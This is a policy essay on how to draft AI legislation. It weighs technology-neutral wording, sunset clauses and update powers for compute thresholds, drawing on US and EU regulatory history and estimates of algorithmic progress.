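Lawyers call wording that avoids naming a technology "technology-neutral". Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined the idea as one of the common slogans of internet policy, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its supporters use the term in several senses. A law might treat competing technologies alike, set a result and let companies choose the method, or use words general enough to cover inventions that don't exist yet. Bennett Moses warned that a law that achieves one of these aims won't necessarily achieve the others.

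Laws written in general words can last. Ronald Leenes, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, describes how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied an old property provision to electricity. The court reasoned that the provision protected people's assets, and that electricity, like other assets, has value and can be transferred.

However, results-based rules can leave companies, especially small ones, unsure which equipment will comply, according to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015). Some regulations therefore give examples of technology that would satisfy the rule, without making it compulsory. An AI statute could easily do the same for safety tests.

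The more serious objection is that wording that lasts can cover conduct nobody debated. Dickinson's best evidence is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote against hackers who broke into government computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine on the internet. The law also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and by the 2000s those words could be read to cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. Employers used the law in workplace disputes for years before the Supreme Court ruled on the question in 2021. The Court held 6–3 that a police officer who had searched a license-plate database for personal reasons hadn't broken the law, because he was entitled to use the database.

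An American phone surveillance statute shows both problems. In 1986 Congress set rules for the "pen register", defined as a device that records the numbers dialed on the telephone line "to which such device is attached". Police later acquired Stingrays, which imitate a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to them. Christopher Izant (2016) explains that phones look for a tower roughly every seven seconds and send identifying data each time. A Stingray isn't attached to any line, so it fitted the 1986 definition badly.

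In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act replaced the definition of a pen register with more neutral words that covered any device or process that captures "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The Justice Department took this to include Stingrays. To use a pen register, officials only had to certify that the information was relevant to an investigation. Congress had chosen that low standard for lists of dialed numbers, and it now applied to a device that could locate a person. In 2015 the department told its agents to get warrants in most cases, but it could withdraw that policy. Representative Blake Farenthold (2017), in *Report on warrantless surveillance shows Congress must update privacy laws*, still blamed an outdated law for phone tracking without probable cause.

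Izant wanted Congress to address the device specifically and set one procedure for every police force. Paul Ohm had made the general case in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). If a law names the tool, police must return to the legislature for a new one, and the legislature has to debate it. Orin Kerr, another law professor, sees an advantage in neutrality. He defends the rule that the Constitution doesn't protect information people hand to a company, partly because, in a Cato Institute critic's summary, the rule stops criminals from using new technology to escape the law.

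A statute that named only Stingrays would not cover police who bought location data from an app company instead. Congress could require a warrant whenever police learn where a phone is in real time, by whatever method. Because that wording specifies the intrusion and not the tool, it would cover new devices without giving officials a power that nobody had considered. Legislators can write such a rule because they can describe the intrusion in advance. They can also do this for AI that helps people make biological weapons, but not for a danger from AI that no one has thought of yet.

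### When a narrow law goes out of date

The usual objection is that narrow laws become outdated fastest, because each added detail can become wrong and only Congress can correct it. Technology-neutral drafting helps only partly. Dickinson notes that Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act in neutral terms, and home video recorders soon produced disputes that its drafters hadn't foreseen.

Supporters answer that an outdated narrow law does limited harm. It covers less over time, and courts, states and other agencies deal with what it misses. A broad mandate that goes wrong can do damage across a whole industry.

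That answer is right about laws that grant a power. If the AI Safety Office may inspect only developers above a compute threshold, and dangerous models fall below it, the office has less to do. But a law that imposes a duty continues to bind people after its reason has gone. Carmakers still had to provide the foot brake, and AI developers would still have to run a safety test named in the statute even if every new model could pass it, safe or not.

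The answer also assumes that other laws can fill the gap. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models. If Congress did that in the same statute that created a narrow federal office, states couldn't regulate model design or training to address dangers outside the office's mandate.

How much a gap matters depends on the harm. If a narrow law on hiring software misses a new product, some applicants are treated unfairly, some of them sue, and Congress can learn from the cases. If the AI Safety Office has no power over an efficient model that can help someone make a pathogen, the first evidence of the gap could be an outbreak.

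Careful limits in the AI Safety Office's statute also would not bind officials who used a different power, as the Trump administration did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5.

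## The case for mandates that expire, and the record of expiry dates

The export controls that officials used against Anthropic's Fable 5 rest on a 2018 statute with no end date. Congress passed it before models like Fable existed, and officials can keep finding new uses for it until Congress passes another law. Supporters of time-limited mandates want Congress to have to vote again on powers like this.

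Adler and Walker make the argument most fully in *Delegation and Time* (2020). Most critics of delegation object to how much power Congress hands over, but Adler and Walker object to how long the grant lasts. An agency can apply an old, broad statute to a problem that the enacting Congress never considered, in a way that the current Congress might reject. Their examples are federal rules on greenhouse gases and the internet. Congress can hold hearings or attach conditions to an agency's budget, but those tools are better for stopping an agency than for updating its statute. Updating a statute takes a new law, and Congress passed only 329 laws in 2015 and 2016, while agencies issued more than 7,200 final rules.

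With a sunset clause, the AI Safety Office closes unless its supporters can win majorities in both chambers (usually 60 votes in the Senate) and the president's signature to renew it, whereas without one its opponents would need the same support to repeal it.

### What legislators know the second time

A temporary law lets legislators act at once without settling the question for good. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that the second vote should usually be better informed than the first, because by then legislators have seen how the law works and know more about the risk. If they passed it soon after a frightening event, the public has also had time to calm down. Gersen allows that public fear isn't always excessive, since people may have ignored the risk before the event.

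Repeated votes also discourage lying. A developer that exaggerates the cost of safety tests this year will face the same committee when the law comes up for renewal. Venture capitalists similarly fund start-ups in stages and keep the option to abandon them.

These benefits depend on how uncertain the legislators were at first. If the first law was right, a second vote takes time and gives opponents an easy chance to end the law. Gersen also warns that legislators may give a law less thought because it is temporary, which would waste the better information. Kysar (2011), a leading critic of temporary laws, doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility at all. Gersen favors temporary laws mainly for newly recognized risks, and AI fits that description well.

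An expiry date also makes a favor worth less to the company that lobbies for it. Suppose a clause in the AI Safety Office's statute saves developers $10 million a year, and they value each year's saving at 90 percent of the year before. In Gersen's notation, where *v* is the yearly benefit and *δ* the discount factor, a permanent clause is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*), or $100 million. A clause that expires after eight years is worth *v*(1 − *δ*⁸)/(1 − *δ*), or about $57 million, so developers should spend less to get it. But they will have to lobby again in year eight, and legislators can then extract something from them a second time, so Gersen leaves open whether legislators gain or lose from the expiry date.

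### Who can afford to wait

Expiry is supposed to return bargaining power to the current legislature, but some legislators gain much more than others. The simplified example used earlier for delegation shows which ones. The regulatory burden runs from 0 to 100, the median legislator wants 50, and drift has pushed the burden to 58. A bill needs the votes of two other legislators, one on each side of the median. If the law expires, the burden falls to 0.

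| Legislators who must agree | If Congress does nothing | Outcome after the best bill the median can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One wants 40, one wants 60 | Burden stays at 58 | 58 (nothing passes) |
| One wants 40, one wants 60 | Law expires, burden falls to 0 | 50 |
| One wants 15, one wants 60 | Burden stays at 58 | 58 (nothing passes) |
| One wants 15, one wants 60 | Law expires, burden falls to 0 | 30 |

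Expiry works as its supporters hope when legislators are moderate. They all dislike having no law, so the median legislator gets exactly the burden they want. But a legislator who wants a burden of 15 hardly minds a lapse and will accept nothing above 30, which leaves the median worse off than under the outdated law at 58. Expiry therefore helps the people who would suffer least from a lapse, and when a law regulates an industry, those people are often its allies.

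John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objects to sunsets in financial law on similar grounds. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that securities reform tends to pass only after a crash because investors are dispersed and poorly organized. Public anger produces strong laws, and the industry weakens them once attention has moved elsewhere. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. A sunset clause would schedule the vote on renewal for the period when public attention is low. Coffee also thinks sunsets are unnecessary, because regulators and lobbyists already trim excessive rules fairly quickly.

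Coffee's main opponent is Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor. Her *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that Congress writes financial law during crises, before anyone understands the causes, and fills it with proposals that advocates had already prepared. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ran to 848 pages and ordered 400 new rules, and within a year regulators had missed 104 of its deadlines. Congress is slow to correct such laws, and took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Romano would put a sunset clause in every crisis law and let regulators grant waivers and run small experiments in the meantime, so that legislators have some evidence when they review the law.

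Romano answers Coffee by pointing out that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial law all year round, and that businesses often disagree, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also argues that his position is contradictory, because if industry dominates the agencies, he shouldn't trust them to repair a flawed law quietly, and a public vote in Congress would be safer.

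The point about contradiction is a good one, but it leaves out what happens when nobody acts. A company that wants an agency to weaken a rule has to persuade the agency to act, but at an expiry date the company can win simply because Congress does nothing. It therefore matters a great deal whether the other side is organized, and for AI it currently is. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI bill in June 2026, two safety groups immediately criticized it in public, and one had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. It is less clear whether such groups would be as active after eight years without a disaster, when nobody could easily tell whether the AI Safety Office had prevented one or had never been needed.

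### Four things that can expire

A sunset clause can end an agency, a power or legal protection, the authorization for a program's funding, or a ban on regulating. The consequences of letting the date pass without renewal differ greatly among these.

| Case | What the date could end | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas state agencies | The agency | Staff review and a vote, usually every 12 years | Review |
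| ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | The agency | Extended in 2008 and 2011, rewritten in 2013, permanent in 2019 | Two routine extensions, then two reviews |
| Utah's Office of AI Policy | The agency | Closing date moved from May 2025 to July 2027 | Extension |
| Export-Import Bank | Its power to take new business | Lapsed for five months in 2015 | Lapse, then reform |
| US chemical-plant security rules | The power to enforce them | Several renewals, then expiry in July 2023 | Lapse |
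| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Legal protection for companies | Expired September 30, 2025, and revived that November | Lapse, then short extensions |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Authorization of its funding | Expired in 2013, but Congress kept paying | Date ignored |
| Safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft | A ban on writing them | End date moved from 2012 to 2015, 2023 and finally 2028 | Repeated extension |

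Texas has the best-known system of expiry dates for agencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes its stages. An agency first evaluates itself. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then analyze its performance and costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency then closes unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it open. Since the late 1970s, Texas has abolished about forty agencies and merged a somewhat larger number into others, but most reviews end in changes to an agency's statute.

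Politicians can also use the threat of closure to pursue unrelated goals. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill that would have kept the state's medical licensing board open. He wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The board survived.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took fifteen years to become permanent. The 2004 regulation that created it set a five-year life and required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2007. EU legislators still extended it twice with little change while they debated its future. They revised its tasks in 2013, and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave it new work on certifying products and removed the end date. A drafter could count this as a success, since the agency proved its worth before it became permanent, but staff spent much of that time not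 knowing whether it would continue.

Utah created its Office of AI Policy in 2024 to study AI and to give companies temporary relief from rules while they test products. The statute would have ended the office after about a year. In early 2025, the legislature had little experience by which to judge the office, and it postponed the expiry date by two years. But in the same session it narrowed the statute's disclosure duties for companies using AI.

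The Department of Homeland Security used to require about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to keep security plans and admit inspectors. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired. It had not been restored when that Congress ended in January 2025. Because inspectors could no longer require plants to admit them, the department also lost its best means of finding out what happened to security there. An AI office that lost its power to demand test results would have the same difficulty showing why it needed the power back.

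The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse at the start of the 2025 government shutdown and revived it in the bill that ended the shutdown. By the following June, it had passed only short extensions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the delay in part to political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, a separate issue from whether companies should be able to share warnings. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

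The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in haste after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had better results. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire. When Congress renewed the law, it made 14 of them permanent and passed numerous reforms. When the rest were about to expire at the end of 2009, Congress passed no comprehensive bill and instead extended them for a year in a defense spending law. In 2011 it extended them again by changing only the date. They lapsed for a day in 2015 before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which changed surveillance law substantially. The expiry dates therefore led to two serious reviews, with routine extensions in between.

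A power can also continue after its statute lapses. The statute behind US export controls expired in August 2001, and Congress didn't replace it until 2018, with the law that officials later used against Fable 5. For the seventeen years in between, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers, so by missing the date Congress lost control of the subject to the president.

Federal programs often have a separate authorization that guides Congress on how much to spend and expires on a set date. House and Senate rules generally forbid money for a program whose authorization has expired, but a member has to object to enforce them, and Adler and Walker report that apparently nobody does. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts the programs that are funded after their authorization expires every year.

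| Fiscal year | Authorizations that had already expired | Those CBO could link to new money | Money for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 971 | All, in that year's count | More than $300 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) gives the 2026 figures, and its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* gives those for 2024. About half of the authorizations in the 2024 count had expired at least ten years earlier, and one had expired in 1980. CBO could not identify funding for most of the authorizations on the 2026 list. Some of those programs may have ended, but CBO warns that they may also have funding it didn't identify. The expiry date had no visible consequence for the 512 that Congress did fund.

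Romano cites the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, as a sunset agency that Congress reconsiders and renews. But Adler and Walker point out that only its funding authorization expires, and by 2020 the commission had operated without a current authorization at least five times. Earlier renewals did sometimes lead Congress to modernize the commission's statute, so an expiry date can be useful even if Congress is able to ignore it.

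Expiry dates work differently for fees. Since the 1990s Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and it has renewed that power every five years. Without the fees, the agency would have to lay off staff and drug approvals would slow. Government auditors warned in 1997 that the FDA would lose about 700 full-time posts if the power lapsed. Companies want faster approvals, so they lobby for renewal. A renewal that the regulated industry wants will probably happen on time, but the fees make the agency dependent on that industry.

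A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until 2012, and Congress kept extending the ban. In 2023, a RAND review that Congress had called for recommended letting the ban expire, but Congress extended it to January 2028.

The Obernolte-Trahan draft has a similar clause, a three-year ban on states specifically regulating the development of AI models. The ban's supporters would have to win a vote to extend it, as the spaceflight companies have done every time, even though an expiry date in principle favors regulation. A state legislator who accepts three years of preemption should therefore plan for the ban to last longer.

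### What studies of the states found

Colorado passed the first American sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version within five years. Many lost interest when the reviews proved slow and expensive, and some cost about as much as they saved. Florida repealed its law in 2011, according to the Mercatus Center.

Romano reads the older surveys favorably because states closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Gersen cites the legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi, who was less generous and judged that only trivial regulations disappeared. Both can be right, since a review might improve agencies that nobody wants to abolish. Brian Baugus and Feler Bose, in a 2015 study for the Mercatus Center, see the process mainly as a bargaining tool. Part-time legislators know much less than the executive branch, and a scheduled threat of closure makes agencies listen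 to them. This argument supports the claim about bargaining power better than the claim about information.

The most ambitious estimate comes from Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones, who compared about sixty years of economic data from states that did and did not adopt sunset laws. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which Quandt wrote, reports that adoption was associated with a 27 percent rise in output per person within ten years. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) gives 59.8 percent in its description of the data. Neither figure is believable as the effect of reviewing agencies. Growth that large almost certainly reflects other differences between the states, and the estimate shrank when the researchers dropped states that matched poorly.

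They also compared each state with a weighted blend of similar states, a method called synthetic control, and found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* credits that strictness for the result. Quandt works at the Cicero Institute. Data from one state also can't separate the effect of its sunset law from everything else that happened there. Even a solid finding about state output would be weak evidence of how sunset laws affect an office whose job is to prevent rare disasters.

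Quandt and Jones do find a plausible pattern over time, in which the gains came in the early rounds of review and then tapered off, perhaps because the first reviews removed the obvious waste and agencies then learned how to pass. Eyal-Cohen's *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (2021) describes a related problem, in which a temporary law wins supporters each time legislators extend it. Her case study is a subsidy that began as a local fix to a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely difficult to repeal. An AI office could become similarly hard to close once auditors and compliance staff depend on it.

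### How to write the date

The first choice is how long the mandate should last. In *A tale of two AI futures*, published in The Hill, law professor Aram Gavoor proposed a "biannual reauthorization requirement" for any new AI agency, apparently meaning a vote every two years. That would keep Congress involved, but Utah's experience suggests that an office that young has little to show its reviewers, and engineers may hesitate to join an agency that could close before they finish a project. Adler and Walker suggest short terms for emergency measures and five to ten years for programs that take time to build. A June 2026 House bill, H.R. 9363, uses five years.

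*Staggered expiry dates* keep renewals from all competing for the same hours of debate, which is why Adler and Walker call a single sunset rule for the whole government "bold, yet foolish". Even under the present system, 308 funding authorizations were due to expire in 2026. Texas spreads its reviews over a rotating schedule and completes them. The Archbridge Institute also recommends staggering, hoping to repeat the strong effect of the first round, but its data contain no test of that. Within one AI statute, Congress could set different expiry dates for the power to fine, the compute threshold and the preemption of state law, so that a dispute over one doesn't close the office.

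A mandatory report before the renewal vote is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Texas legislators often adopt the changes that their reviewers propose. But the EU's first evaluation of ENISA led to a plain extension, and Congress went against the advice it had asked for on spaceflight. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, compare the costs and benefits of major rules after they take effect. It recommends a pilot study first, which is sensible given how little anyone has measured. For an AI office, the report should also list the dangerous capabilities that tests found, what developers changed as a result, and which risky models fell outside the office's coverage.

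*The default*, meaning what happens if Congress doesn't act by the expiry date, probably matters most. If the program continues, Congress tends to ignore the date, as it does with funding authorizations. If everything stops, Congress has a reason to act, but one senator can end a program that nearly the whole House supports. Adler and Walker suggest a middle option, in which an agency could still enforce its existing rules and permits after the date but couldn't issue new ones. The Export-Import Bank's lapse worked roughly like this, and Congress renewed the bank within months and reformed it at the same time.

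That design suits power stations, which run for decades under the same permit, but AI developers replace their models so often that an office limited to the models it already covered would soon oversee nothing important. A better default would keep the testing and inspection duties in force, including for new models, and take away things that developers and safety groups value. For example, the office could lose its power to write new rules, and federal preemption of state AI laws could end on the same day. Developers would then face many sets of state rules, and safety groups would have an office that couldn't adapt, so both would have reasons to ask for a renewal.

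Congress could also commit in advance to voting on renewals, as Adler and Walker propose, using the procedure that has long barred amendments and filibusters on trade agreements. With such a rule, the chemical-plant program would probably have survived in 2023, since no single senator could have blocked it. But even an unwelcome default doesn't ensure that Congress acts on time. If the US farm bill lapses for long enough, agricultural policy reverts to a 1938 law that almost nobody wants, yet Congress passed the 2014 farm bill about two years late.

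## The case for update powers written into the law

An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a whole statute when only one number may be out of date. Supporters of update powers would have Congress decide in advance which parts are likely to become outdated. Congress would keep control of the goal, the penalties and the limits on the AI Safety Office's powers, and the office would revise the lists, numbers and test methods on a schedule, within those limits.

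An agency can't use ordinary rulemaking to change a figure that Congress wrote into the statute. An update clause lets the agency do so, but only for named items. This is close to the limited discretion that Callander and Krehbiel's median legislator prefers, and it leaves Congress to decide how much risk to accept, as Bull wants.

### Lists, numbers, clocks and emergencies

The simplest device is a list that an agency can extend. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules and lets the attorney general add, move or remove drugs. The attorney general has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before using it, the DEA must weigh eight factors, including the drug's potential for abuse and the risk to public health. It must also get a scientific evaluation from the health department, and it can't list a drug if the department recommends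 against it. An AI statute could list dangerous capabilities in the same way. Congress might start with the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and let the oversight agency add another capability if tests show that a model has it and that the capability could cause mass casualties.

A number that the office can update needs a starting value, a range and grounds for changing it. Congress could set the compute trigger at 10²⁶ operations, let the office move it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and require published evidence for each change. Without the range, a director who disliked the law could raise the trigger until the law covered no models.

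A review schedule set by law requires the agency to reexamine its lists and numbers even when it would rather not. The Clean Air Act (title 42 of the U.S. Code), for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a "thorough review" of its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and to revise them where appropriate.

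Emergency listing lets an agency skip the slow steps for a limited time. Since 1984 the DEA has been able to put a drug in the strictest schedule after 30 days' notice if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing now lasts two years, or three if the agency has started the full procedure. The AI Safety Office could use a similar power if a developer's tests revealed a danger not yet on the list.

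### Who can stop a bad revision

Legislators may also want a way to stop a revision they dislike. The European Union's standard procedure for this is the delegated act. Legislators can authorize the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend "non-essential" parts of a law, but the law must define the aim, scope and duration of that power. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a set period, often two or three months. Either body can also revoke the power. In September 2016 the Parliament rejected the Commission's rules on information sheets for retail investment products by 602 votes to 4, and the underlying law took effect a year late. The EU can move the AI Act's compute threshold in either direction (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

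The US Constitution does not let one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision on its own. American immigration law once let officials cancel a person's deportation and let either chamber reverse them by resolution. The House used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the House by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that reversing the officials' decision was an act of legislation, so it needed passage by both chambers and either the president's signature or an override of a presidential veto. Justice Powell (1983), who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that Congress had put such vetoes in "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s.

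The Court struck down the veto but left the officials' power in place. Congress had granted that power on the understanding that either chamber could check it, and officials then held it without the check. An update clause should therefore specify what happens to the power if a court removes its safeguard.

Congress can still require an agency to report a revision and wait before it takes effect, which gives members time to pass a law against it. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast procedure for passing such laws, but the president can veto them, and presidents rarely sign laws that cancel rules their own appointees wrote. Congress has used the procedure mostly to cancel rules left by a previous president. It could instead have revisions lapse unless it enacts them, but that would bring back the gridlock the update clause was meant to avoid.

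### How often agencies update their rules

American governments have often promised to revisit old rules but have seldom shown results. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for federal programs that did revisit them. They started with reports from nearly 40 agencies, filed after President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days in 1992 to remove unnecessary rules. The researchers found 11 candidates in these reports and 12 more by asking lawyers and officials. Nine government-wide reforms brought the total to 32.

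To qualify, an initiative had to have taken place and changed substantive rules. It also had to combine a prior commitment to re-examine a policy with an organized effort to gather new evidence. More than half failed the first requirement, including six policies that promised reviews every two, three or five years. McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of these reviews had happened. The highway safety agency did study the effects of its past rules, but it failed because its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

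Five programs qualified, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Five out of 32 isn't a success rate for update clauses, because many of the 32 were presidential orders or agency promises with no statute behind them, and the search was informal. All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted substantive self-correction, so a legislature that wants updates probably has to require them.

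The law also has to fund updates. Scientists reviewed the recommended daily allowances for nutrients about every five years until core funding for the reviews ended in 1995. Since then, reviews have happened only when enough sponsors have agreed to pay for them.

In aviation, safety reviews follow accidents instead of a fixed schedule. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the department that regulates airlines. The board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations across all forms of transport. An AI statute could likewise require a review after any serious incident, which would be quicker than waiting for a scheduled one.

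### Air standards and drug schedules

The air quality program is the fullest test of mandatory review deadlines, and the EPA has often missed them. By 1994 the agency had gone almost 12 years without reviewing the science on particulate matter. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994), a federal court held that the EPA had "nullified" Congress's scheme. The court ordered it to finish the review by January 1997, nearly two years earlier than the agency had proposed. The EPA also missed its deadline for carbon monoxide, which it had last reviewed in 1994, and a court again ruled against it. In 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity (2022) sued over three more overdue reviews.

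McCray and colleagues report that the EPA eventually completed its late reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The early standard for particulate matter counted all suspended particles. After studies showed that small particles did the most harm, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometers and later added a standard for those under 2.5. Congress paid for a ten-year research program to inform the coming reviews. By one calculation, limits on particulate matter account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. Nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the review deadlines, but a fixed limit on visible smoke would have missed the small particles.

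Adding a drug to the list of controlled substances is much faster and easier than removing one. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to temporarily list all fentanyl-related substances at once, because chemists kept altering the opioid slightly to escape the list. Congress repeatedly extended the listing and made it permanent in 2025. In contrast, campaigners first petitioned to move marijuana out of the strictest schedule in 1972, and the litigation ended in 1994 with the drug still there. An AI list might also be easier to expand than to shorten, because officials risk more blame for removing a danger too early than for keeping it listed too long.

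### How fast a compute trigger goes out of date

Suppose that a model needs 10²⁶ training operations today before it can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that Congress sets the threshold for oversight by the AI Safety Office at that amount. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after three years a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-seventh of the threshold.

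Published estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The newest is from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four earlier studies into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. But half of the weight in that rate goes to the compute needed to run a model, while the trigger counts the compute used to train one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) has the latest estimate for training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

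The lowest figure in the table below comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds training data and model size fixed and so leaves out gains from better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale and compares their training compute. Its central figure is sixfold, but it could be fourfold or twentyfold depending on which generation of Meta's LLaMA models is used for calibration. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

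| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | About 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The assumption above | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10²³ |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At Epoch AI's rate, the fixed trigger is a thousand times too high after three years. Many universities and small companies could afford to train with 10²³ operations, which takes roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips running for a month at 40 percent of peak speed.

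The right rate for the office depends on which risk it wants to prevent. If it wants to stop anyone from reaching a known danger, the progress of latecomers matters most. MIRI measures that progress, though its figure depends on subjective weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, traces most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in model design that help more as training runs get larger. This would mean that small developers gain less than the averages suggest, although Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and that the results for 10²³ are extrapolations.

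### Raising, lowering or replacing the trigger

As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). A developer that uses 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations today and keeps up that pace will reach 10²⁶ in three years. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028 (90 percent range 45 to 148). They checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, but they had also used those years to build it, so the check is weak.

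Some of these models would be harmless, such as the weather-forecasting system mentioned earlier. But three years of better algorithms would make a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁶ operations far more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The later model would be harmless only if defenses had also improved, for example through better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The next table uses Epoch AI's tenfold rate and Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. For the relative trigger, it uses an assumed 10²⁷ operations for today's largest training run.

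| What the office does | Trigger after three years | How far above the dangerous level | Models covered by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | 81 |
| Raises it tenfold | 10²⁷ | 10,000 times | 27 |
| Ties it to a tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 64,000 times | About 15 new ones a year |
| Lowers it as algorithms improve | 10²³ | Not above it | More than 165 |

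Raising the trigger keeps the office's work manageable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. A trigger tied to the largest training run would have the same effect without a new decision each year. Either choice makes sense if the main worry is a new danger that appears first in the largest models, but neither works against a known danger that becomes cheaper to reproduce.

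Lowering the trigger keeps up with the known danger but greatly increases the number of developers the office must watch. At the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used had 54 models above 10²³, compared with four above 10²⁵. The office also cannot keep lowering the trigger forever. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The regime it describes would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, because it goes far beyond changing a number.

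Lawmakers could replace training compute with a different unit, but some alternatives go out of date too. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered models that cost $100 million to train. Better hardware lets a dollar buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so after three years $100 million would buy 3.4 times as much. The bill's threshold would have risen in compute terms while the compute needed to build a dangerous model fell. A training-compute threshold also misses capability gained after training. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches obligations to that compute.

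A better replacement uses compute only to decide which models to test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats it as an initial filter. A developer whose model passed a low trigger, perhaps 10²⁴ at first, would register the model and run a short standard test. Inspections and fines for unsafe practices would apply only if the test showed that the model had a listed capability. The office could then lower the trigger without sending inspectors to every small laboratory. It would need power to change the test and the unit as well as the number, as the EPA did when it moved from smoke to fine particles.

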